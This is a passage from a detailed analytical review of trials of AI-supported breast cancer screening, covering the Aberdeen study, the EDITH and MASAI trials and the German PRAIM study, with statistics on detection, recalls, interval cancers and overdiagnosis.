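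The routine readers found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom they had decided not to recall, or 12.4% of all women in the study. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of these cases together. They were instructed to recall women with visibly suspicious findings or subtle changes that might point to cancer. This standard came from the British programme's reviews of interval cancers, in which experts look back at the earlier mammogram and grade what a reader could have seen. In effect, the panel was to recall a woman if such a review would have judged her mammogram a missed chance to detect cancer.

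They recalled 55 women (4.1%), and 11 had cancer. That is one extra cancer and five extra recalls per 1,000 women screened. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and three of the four in-situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive. Arbitrators had sent four of the 11 women home during the routine reading, and the AI's flag led to their recall.

The instruction may have made less difference than it seems. Without such an instruction, the Stockholm panel recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and the Hungarian reviewers recalled 4.0% in routine use. About 20% of the women whom the Aberdeen panel recalled had cancer, close to the 22% among the service's routine recalls, which suggests the panel applied roughly its usual standard. The comparison with Stockholm is loose, though, because the AI in Aberdeen flagged a larger share of women and many of the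 added flags were probably weak. Only a second panel judging the same women without the instruction could have isolated its effect.

A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch. The panel settled 63% of them within 30 seconds, and recalled only 7 of those 848 women, three of whom had cancer. Of the 16 reviews that took over two minutes, five ended in recall. For the women it dismissed, the panel recorded its reasons:

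| Main reason for dismissing the AI's flag | Share of 1,290 dismissals |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the previous mammogram | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion visible | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

de Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could judge the AI's flags critically and override them. There was certainly little automation bias in a panel that rejected 96% of what the AI flagged. But a panel that had stopped taking the flags seriously would also be quick, and its stopwatch times would look the same. The most common reason for dismissal is the one that deserves following up, since earlier images also contributed to many of the overruled cancers in the British arbitration experiment.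 The study has no interval cancer results yet.

### One live workflow and sixteen calculated ones

The Aberdeen team specified 17 ways of using the AI before collecting any data. Only one, an extra review of the cases the AI flagged, was used in live screening. For the other 16, the researchers combined the stored decisions of the human readers and the AI, much as Google's team had done in 2020. In some of these workflows the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first, and in others only when both judge the mammogram normal.

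| Workflow, compared with routine double reading | Cancers found (routine: 106) | Recalls | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags reviewed after double reading (live) | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| The same with a stricter threshold | 116 | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader when both pass the woman | 106 | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 105 | −5.8% | −44% |
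| Main workflow: the first and third rows combined | 117 | −0.8% | −31% |

The rows with fewer readings use different thresholds, and the team calculated others in between. Recalls fall in the third row because the second reader no longer flags women whom the first reader and the AI have both passed. Arbitrators used to recall some of those women, but none of those recalled turned out to have cancer. In the main workflow, extra recalls from AI flags offset this reduction.

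The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each AI flag. In the live study two or three people did, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively. A lone reviewer might also have recalled a different set of women. The calculations also assume that the first reader behaves the same when no colleague will read the mammogram afterwards, and a live test would check this. Aberdeen's readers knew they were in a study, and their routine detection rate of 9.7 per 1,000 was higher than the 8.0 in earlier data from the same service.

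The thresholds were a problem here too. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the software before the start, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds from older local data and allowed no changes to the X-ray machines. The AI still flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. In Stockholm, the researchers chose a threshold at which they expected one radiologist with AI to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and the gain was about twice that. Services can limit the workload by sending only the examinations with the highest scores to the panel. *AI software as a third reader*, another live study, refers only examinations with a risk score of 10.

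### Britain's EDITH trial

In all three studies, each woman was compared with herself, so none of them can measure a change in interval cancers between groups. Britain's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is meant to do that. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in the British trial registry, about 30 screening centres will include 660,000 women. Chance decides for each clinic day which of three groups its women belong to:

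- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, then AI in place of the second.
- AI first. If it rates the likelihood of cancer as low, one person reads the images, and if high, two do. Readers can see the AI's rating, and examinations with a very high score always go to arbitration.

At least one person reads every mammogram in all three groups, and people make all the final decisions. Each centre uses one AI product, assigned at random. In February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would use five products and start testing that April. Recruitment began in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The government's first announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, already described the technology as letting one specialist safely do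 what two do now, although that is one of the things the trial is meant to test.

The two main outcomes in EDITH are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Screening in Hungary and Aberdeen reached that gain by adding AI to two human readers, but EDITH has no group that does this. EDITH's second group is closest to the use of one radiologist with AI in Stockholm, where the gain was 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

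EDITH can test several things that the earlier studies had to assume. Readers in the AI groups will know that they are the only person looking, or will see the AI's rating before they form an opinion, so the results will include any effect on their attention. The researchers also plan to record reader behaviour by experience, time on task and number of mammograms read in a sitting. Aberdeen's figures left out women whose images the AI could not process. EDITH will keep such women in their randomly assigned groups, where their two human readings will dilute any benefit, as they would in a national programme.

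The most useful comparison is of interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening. If these do not fall in the AI groups by as much as detection initially rose, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. The comparison is fair only if the centres read the next mammograms the same way for all three groups.

Even 660,000 women may not be enough for a clear answer on interval cancers. Each group will have about 220,000 women and, at the English rate of 2 per 1,000, about 440 interval cancers. If AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and a quarter of these would otherwise have surfaced between screenings (the same share as among the later cancers in Quinn's English data), the AI group would have about 55 fewer interval cancers. Chance alone can produce a difference nearly that large, so a real benefit of this size would have roughly an even chance of being statistically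 significant. In Aberdeen, where about 22 interval cancers would be expected, the same effect would be too small to detect.

A weakness of the design is that every centre runs all three arrangements, so the same people will read with AI on some clinic days and without it on others. Habits from the AI days may carry over, which would make the groups look more alike than they would be in services that used only one method.

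The registry lists November 2028 as the end of recruitment, but CNA gives the trial three years from its late start, which would take it to the end of 2029. The first analysis will cover detection and recall, before the researchers have counted interval cancers. The final analysis cannot come before 2032, because every woman must first be screened again or followed for more than three years. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the results will appear "after a number of years". In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

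## The Swedish randomised trial, MASAI

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) already has interval cancer results, which EDITH, a trial about six times its size, will not have before 2032. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading, then counted the cancers that surfaced over the next two years.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) checked the results for the first 80,000 women to make sure that the new procedure was not missing cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) described the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing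 AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancer rate, which the trial was designed to measure. Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led the trial, had also led the look-back study of 429 Swedish interval cancers.

### Scores, marks and a die

The women attended routine screening in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg between April 2021 and December 2022. They were in the trial unless they opted out, and 172 of 106,106 did. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to a group. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the assignment. The radiologists did know, so each rolled a die before a reading session instead of choosing which group to read. They read from the control group on a 1, 2 or 3 and from the AI group on a 4, 5 or 6.

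Two radiologists read every control examination, and the second could see the first one's opinion, as in north-east Scotland. In the AI group, the score from version 1.7 of Transpara determined how many radiologists read each examination. The highest-scoring 1%, those above 9.8 on the software's finer scale, were labelled 10H. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The table shows the rules and the cancers found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of these women, 306 got no score, and two radiologists read their images.

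| AI score | Radiologists reading | Marks available | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, below the top 1% | Two | Yes | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10H | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 | 278 |

In Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen, radiologists formed an opinion before they saw the AI's result. In MASAI they saw the AI's score first, in the worklist and again on the screen, and only its marks stayed hidden until they had finished looking. Lång's team wanted the score to influence the reading, hoping that radiologists would miss fewer cancers among high-risk women and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women. A radiologist who knows that one in 14 women in the pile has cancer will probably look harder and recall more readily. One who knows that the figure is one in 5,000 will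 be less inclined to recall a woman over a harmless shadow.

Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Each of the 53,043 women in the AI group had one reading, the 3,800 who scored 10 and the 368 who had no score had a second, and each of the 2,023 consensus meetings took two radiologists. These add up to 61,257, nine more than the published count. Consensus meetings were about as common in both groups, whereas in the British experiment with Google's software, work moved from reading to arbitration. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

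### More cancers for almost no extra false alarms

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists did (confidence interval 9 to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, made up of 76 more with cancer and seven more false alarms. A looser threshold for recall cannot explain this result, because it would have brought far more false alarms, as the Dutch radiologists' scores showed. Radiologists working with the software must have been better than the pairs at telling which women had cancer.

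The trial cannot show which part of the procedure produced the improvement. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to things they would have overlooked, or the high scores may have made them look longer. Because the radiologists knew which group they were reading, they may also have read one more carefully than the other.

The radiologists did not simply follow the software. They recalled 39% of the 655 women labelled 10H, dismissing about 400 despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues take this as proof that radiologists must make the final decision to keep false alarms rare, and the recall figures support them. But in the interim data, 72% of the recalled 10H women had cancer, so, as in the first Hungarian pilot, some of the dismissed women may well have had cancer too.

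The gain also grew during the trial. After 80,000 women it was 20%, and could just about have been chance. Among the last 26,000 women, 94 cancers were detected in the AI group and 59 in the control group (the final counts minus the interim ones), a gain of more than half. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it as they saw what became of the women they recalled. This is plausible, and only Lång knew the interim results while the trial was enrolling. But the difference between the two periods could still be due to chance.

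### Which cancers they were

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The AI group had 58 more invasive cancers of up to 2 centimetres and four fewer larger ones. It had 46 more invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes and five more that had.

Pathologists also grade a tumour from I to III by how abnormal it looks, and grade I tumours usually grow slowly. In their summary, Hernström and colleagues stress that low-grade in-situ cancer did not increase, with three cases in each group. They do not mention there that 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I and only six were grade III. Of the extra in-situ cancers, 12 were high-grade and nine were intermediate.

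The statistician Stephen Duffy, professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, had asked for this breakdown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography*, published in 2023, he said that some of the extra cancers might be harmless, but that this would be less of a worry if the mix of grades and subtypes was similar in both groups. The mix was fairly similar, with a small tilt towards slower-growing tumours in the AI group. Grade I tumours made up 37% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 31% in the control group, and in-situ cancers made up 20% and 17% of all cancers found. I don't think these percentages can settle whether some of the extra cancers were harmless.

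### What 0.88 means

Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers). These counts match the reported sensitivities of 80.5% in the AI group, or 338 / (338 + 82), and 73.8% in the control group, or 262 / (262 + 93).

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. In a programme of 100,000 women, that range runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more.

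MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to standard double reading in its rate of interval cancers. Most women in the AI group would have one reader instead of two, so the researchers expected that some cancers might be missed. In exchange for nearly halving the reading, they set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers (a ratio of 1.20), or about one extra per 2,800 women. To show non-inferiority, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18.

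MASAI narrowly met its main goal. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the formula that reproduces the published confidence interval would give an upper end of 1.21, and the trial would have missed that goal even though the ratio still favoured AI.

Showing a reduction is harder, because the whole confidence interval must then lie below 1.00. The researchers had planned to test for a reduction as a second question, and they did not find a statistically significant one (p = 0.41). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about four out of ten such trials. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, the AI group would have needed 68 or fewer, about a quarter less, to show a reduction. Confirming a true fall of 12% would take more than half a million women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had. A modest reduction is still the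 best single guess from these data, but it has not been established.

Much of the coverage treated the reduction in interval cancers as established. The software maker's announcement, ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), has a 12% reduction in its title. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI-supported screening had lowered the number of interval cancers and called the trial the "first time AI has been shown to improve the outcomes of patients", although it did not measure survival. In the same article, Lång more carefully said that patients will probably benefit if interval cancers can be lowered. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, wrote of "significant decreases", although the reduction was not statistically significant. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, gave the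 trial's 89 and 75 invasive interval cancers as rates per 1,000 women, when they are totals for groups of about 53,000.

### Fewer aggressive interval cancers?

Gommers and colleagues also sorted the interval cancers by type. "Non-luminal A" covers every invasive subtype except luminal A, which is sensitive to hormones and usually has the best outlook. They present these counts as descriptive. The intervals in the last three rows come from applying the trial's formula to the counts.

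| Interval cancers | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| Larger than 2 centimetres | 38 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.52 to 1.21 |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 | 0.49 to 1.08 |

Every row favours AI, and ScreenPoint's figure of 27% fewer aggressive cancers comes from the last one, but every confidence interval includes 1.00. The rows are also weaker support for each other than they seem, because a large, invasive, triple-negative tumour counts in all four. Splitting 175 cancers in several ways will also produce some split with a bigger gap than the overall one. A real benefit would produce this pattern, so the same subtypes are worth checking in EDITH.

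### 76 more found, 11 fewer later

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, and there were 11 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra detections. The gap between extra detections and the reduction in interval cancers was similar with tomosynthesis.

The gap is easy to miss if one looks at sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant gain that several reports led with. Programme sensitivity rises with every extra detection, useful or not. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, and the AI group had had the same 93 as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement would therefore have occurred without any reduction in interval cancers.

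The gap is more informative when both counts are split by type. The interval figures in the second and third rows follow by subtraction, and the in-situ figures agree with the in-situ sensitivities of 90.7 and 91.8% that Allegretto reports.

| Type of cancer | Found at screening, AI / control | Difference | Interval cancers, AI / control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98 / 77 | +21 | 43 / 59 | −16 |
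| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 / 140 | +32 | 32 / 30 | +2 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | +23 | 7 / 4 | +3 |
| All | 338 / 262 | +76 | 82 / 93 | −11 |

Radiologists with AI found 21 more cancers of the faster-growing subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared later, as one would expect if AI caught tumours that were about to cause symptoms. They also found 55 more luminal A and in-situ cancers, but no fewer of these appeared later. These tumours grow slowly, so few would have caused symptoms within two years even if screening had missed them.

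The numbers in each cell are small, and this comparison was not among the trial's planned tests, so it deserves the same caution as the interval cancer subtypes. The number of tumours larger than 2 centimetres is a more cautious measure of benefit, because overdiagnosis of small tumours cannot inflate it. There were 82 such tumours in the AI group and 96 in the control group, counting both those found at screening and those found in the interval. The difference favours AI but could easily be due to chance.

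### Where the other 65 came from

By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation.

Many of the 76 extra detections were probably next-round cancers, found a year and a half to two years early. In the British look-back data from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's software flagged a quarter of interval cancers and the same share of next-round cancers. Suppose that AI-supported reading in Sweden also caught equal shares of both. Judging by the control group, a Swedish screening round finds about 2.8 cancers for each interval cancer, so preventing 11 interval cancers should mean finding about 31 next-round cancers early. Together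 these account for 42 of the extra detections, leaving 34 unexplained.

Those 34 are not an estimate of overdiagnosis, because the calculation depends heavily on the figure of 11 prevented interval cancers. If AI prevented 20, which is well within the trial's margin of error, the same reasoning implies that it also brought forward the detection of 56 next-round cancers, and all 76 are accounted for. If it prevented five, 57 remain unaccounted for.

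Overdiagnosis would look the same at this stage. The grade I invasive cancers and the nine extra intermediate-grade in-situ cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Lång and colleagues raised the possibility themselves in 2023, noting that AI may be oversensitive to calcifications, the usual sign of in-situ cancer. They also pointed to the American clinics Fenton studied, where only in-situ detection had risen. MASAI's final results look better than Fenton's, since most of the extra cancers were invasive.

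The remaining possible explanation is chance. The margin of error on the 29% gain extends down to 9%, or about 24 extra cancers. Counting all cancers diagnosed, including interval cancers, the AI group had 18% more, with a margin of about 2 to 36%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess, but 25 or so extra tumours in one group would not be unusual. If the AI group did start with more tumours, it would also have had more interval cancers as a result, and the trial would understate the reduction in them.

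*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* acknowledged that the 12% was not significant, but concluded that the extra cancers, being mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast, suggested "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That does not follow, because an invasive tumour that would never have caused trouble is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) rightly notes that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints of the trial, so the effect of AI reading on both is unknown.

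### What the next round can show

As in EDITH, the next screening round should help separate early detection from overdiagnosis. If all 65 extra cancers were next-round cancers found early, the AI group should have about 65 fewer at its next screening, perhaps 200 instead of the 262 the control group had in the first round. That difference would be visible. If half were overdiagnosed, the difference would be about 30, which might not be distinguishable from chance. AI reading will also have found some tumours two or more rounds early, so the gap may close slowly.

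The results of that next round will depend on whether radiologists use AI to read it. If they read both groups without AI, any cancers that AI brought forward will be missing from the AI group and present in the control group. If they read both with AI, the software will also find the control group's harmless tumours, and the two groups' totals will even out whether or not there was overdiagnosis.

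A one-off rise in detection is expected when a programme switches to a more sensitive test, because the first round finds tumours that the old test missed and later rounds find fewer. Lång and colleagues call this a prevalence effect and say that only repeated screening will show how much of their gain it explains. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round and the longer-term rate of advanced cancers, and is working out the costs.

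### One region, one system, one round

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, on images from one model of X-ray machine and with one version of one AI product. Scores can shift when the machines change, as they did with Google's software in London. Even in MASAI, 7.2% of women received a score of 10, rather than the intended 10%. The Swedish programme also recalls very few women and starts at age 40. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone.

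The Spanish radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez listed several of these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but considered the 12% reduction real and clinically important. In Hall's interviews, the American radiologist Wendie Berg called the trial "an excellent use case for AI" but noted that it covered a single round. Amy Patel noted that American radiologists normally read alone, so MASAI provides little evidence of what AI would add for them. The procedure would save hardly any readings in the United States, and the trial had no group in which one radiologist read without AI.

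In Stockholm, where the software worked as a separate reader, the detection gain was smaller, at 4%. Ciurescu and colleagues report the two trials separately as their main result because the trials tested different procedures. Hernström and colleagues think the difference in detection may come from the software or from letting radiologists see its output while they read. They also cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 with AI, but that study compared its women with earlier patients and kept double reading.

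Newer software may not do much for interval cancers, the outcome that matters most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one.

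Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting the procedure. It has good support as a way to save readings, since the reading workload fell by nearly half and the interval cancer rate did not rise beyond the agreed margin. Whether that holds after years of use depends partly on the radiologists. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias, since false alarms did not increase, but warned that people may come to rely on the software too much once they believe it is safe. False alarms reveal only one kind of over-reliance. A radiologist who skims an examination because it scored 3 may miss a cancer without raising a false alarm. To look for this, Lång's team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms, so that it can compare low-scoring women whose mammograms were read once with AI and those whose mammograms were read twice without it.

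## Routine use in Germany and Denmark

While MASAI was still enrolling women, radiologists in Germany and Denmark were using AI to read mammograms in routine screening. The German study covers more than four times as many women as MASAI. Women in both countries were not randomly assigned to AI reading, so differences in detection may be due to the software or to something else.

### A tag before the reading, an alert after it

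*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German study, PRAIM, which analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. The study ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists. The software was made by Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the authors. All sites used double reading, with a consensus conference for flagged women.

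Vara's software has two functions, each with its own neural network and threshold. The first puts a "normal" tag on examinations that look clearly unsuspicious, which were 57% of those in the study. Radiologists see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. The second function, the safety net, covers the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist calls one of these examinations normal, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. The remaining 42% of examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

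Only the tag can influence the radiologist's first opinion. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce recalls. The same bias could lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer.

### Radiologists chose when to use it

Radiologists could read any examination in Vara's viewer or in their ordinary one. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, the other reader worked without AI.

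During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists were reading all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, which listed them separately for quick reading, and then switching to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated in the same program. This put more of the easier examinations in the AI group, where 59.4% had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Women with cancer were therefore more likely to end up among the controls.

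Eisemann's team had not expected this and had to change the analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that radiologists would read it with AI (the propensity score), based on which pair of radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists read about equally often with and without AI.

For example, suppose a pair reads 1,000 tagged examinations, 800 of them with AI, and 1,000 untagged ones, 300 of them with AI. Each examination's weight is the probability that it would have landed in the other group. Among the tagged examinations, the 800 read with AI get a weight of 0.2 each and the other 200 get 0.8 each, so each group totals 160. Among the untagged ones, the 300 read with AI get 0.7 each and the other 700 get 0.3 each, so each group totals 210. Before weighting, 73% of the AI group and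 22% of the control group had a tag, compared with 43% of both groups afterwards. Pairs who always or never used the AI viewer get a weight of zero, so the result mainly describes pairs who used it for some examinations but not others.

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
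| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The published result, which is weighted, is that the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (margin of error 5.7 to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. Without weighting, the AI group had 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. The tag habit gave the AI group easier examinations, so it cannot explain the extra recalls. The pairs who used the AI most often probably recalled more women to begin with, and the weighting removes that difference.

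The estimated gain depends heavily on the weighting, so flaws in the weighting could distort it. When the researchers added age, breast density and screening round to the model, and when they adjusted for each radiologist separately, the gain stayed between 17% and 19%. They also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to a sham intervention that should have no effect. It gave a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of about 10% either way, so the method could still have a bias half the size of the gain.

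The weighting also treats all untagged examinations alike. Among these, the AI rated 3.7% suspicious enough for an alert in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had more cancers among its difficult examinations from the start, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Differences between sites could also explain this gap, and the weighting would correct for those. The study's data are public, so other researchers could check which explanation is right.

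### What became of the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. In 1,726 of them no alert appeared, since the radiologist using Vara's viewer had already found the examination suspicious. That left 2,233 alerts:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Alert shown after a radiologist had called the examination normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
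| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

Radiologists recalled women more often after these alerts than after AI flags in the live studies where AI was a separate reader. In Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen, they recalled 4 to 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Here 24% of alerts ended in a recall, partly because Vara issues them only for a much smaller and more suspicious group. More than a third of the recalled women had cancer.

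Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but each alert followed one radiologist's reading, and the other radiologist may already have flagged some of the same women. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, just over half. Some of these women may have had cancer; 1% would be about 12 women. Another 536 women had an accepted alert but were not recalled. The researchers planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out what happened to the women whose alerts were rejected and how many interval cancers each group had. The third year ended in February 2026 for the last women screened. The University of Lübeck's official project page, *PRAIM*, lists the study as finished in April 2025 and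 the original paper as its only result. No follow-up appears to have been published by December 2026.

Even complete follow-up may not show a benefit. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a system with the same two kinds of score on Norwegian mammograms. Only 8.1% of interval cancers were among the 1% of examinations with the highest scores. At the German rate of 2.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the AI group would have about 570 interval cancers without any alerts, and alerts on 8% of them could prevent at most about 50. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size between the two groups. If alerts prevented so few, most of the 204 cancers would be ones that the next screening would have found or that would never have caused symptoms.

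### Cancers behind a normal tag

Automation bias would show up in a different place, among examinations that the AI wrongly tagged as normal. If radiologists trusted the tag too much, they should find fewer of these cancers when they could see it. The software computed the tag for the control group too, which allows a rough comparison:

| Examinations tagged normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag not used |
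|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed in consensus | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Had a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers. They found 20, which is consistent with over-reliance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55 (95% interval 0.31 to 1.00), so chance is a barely plausible explanation. If they had found three more cancers, chance would have been an easily plausible explanation.

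Selection could also explain the gap. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination had a reason to submit it through the ordinary viewer, where it was easier to discuss with colleagues, and that would move cancers into the control group. The other rows do not suggest careless reading either, since consensus conferences discussed about the same share of women in both groups and recalled slightly more in the AI group. The shortfall in cancers appeared only at biopsy. In more than half of the AI group, though, one reader had no AI, and that reader's flags may have kept the consensus rate up. Even if the tag accounted for all 16 missing cancers, the loss would be small beside the 204 found after alerts.

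Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds and untagged ones in 30. Examinations involving the safety net took a median of 99 seconds. The researchers could not time the control group, so they don't know whether the tag sped up the reading or easy images take less time anyway.

They also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group and recalled 15% fewer women, but would have missed the 20 cancers. In a programme of 100,000 women, about 57,000 mammograms would go unread, and 7 to 13 cancers that radiologists now find would be missed, depending on which column of the table one uses.

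Vara's software now has European certification to issue results for clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, where national guidelines allow it, AuntMinnieEurope reports in *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. At least one radiologist must read the remaining examinations. The calculation from PRAIM kept two readers for these, so it doesn't cover a programme that also uses only one reader for them. The German guideline states that AI has the potential to replace part of double reading with results at least as good, according to DocCheck, a German medical news site. Vara says more than half of the German programme already uses its software, MedTech Dive reported.

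Vara monitors each site's threshold, X-ray machines, recall rate and detection rate, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these drift too far. These checks can reveal drift, but they cannot find a cancer in a mammogram that no radiologist has read.

### More in-situ cancer

After weighting, detection of in-situ cancer in PRAIM rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. About six in ten of the extra cancers were therefore in situ, compared with three in ten in MASAI.

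The alerts account for only part of this. Of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 61 were in situ, or 0.23 per 1,000 women, while the total rise was 0.6. The rest may be due to chance or to differences between the groups that remained after weighting. The lower rate of grade III tumours in the AI group, 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8, may have the same explanations, because an alert can add cancers but cannot directly remove them. Missing data may also explain part of that gap, because 9% of the invasive tumours in the AI group had no recorded grade, about twice the share in the control group.

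Eisemann and colleagues suggest that some of the in-situ cancers would have become invasive and surfaced later, in which case finding them early was worthwhile, but they accept that others may have been overdiagnosed. The alerts that radiologists rejected could help to tell these apart, because whatever the AI had marked in those women was not removed. If many of the women later developed invasive cancer, the AI had been marking dangerous disease. If almost none did, the accepted alerts probably included some harmless tumours too. The comparison would be imperfect, since radiologists presumably rejected the less convincing marks.

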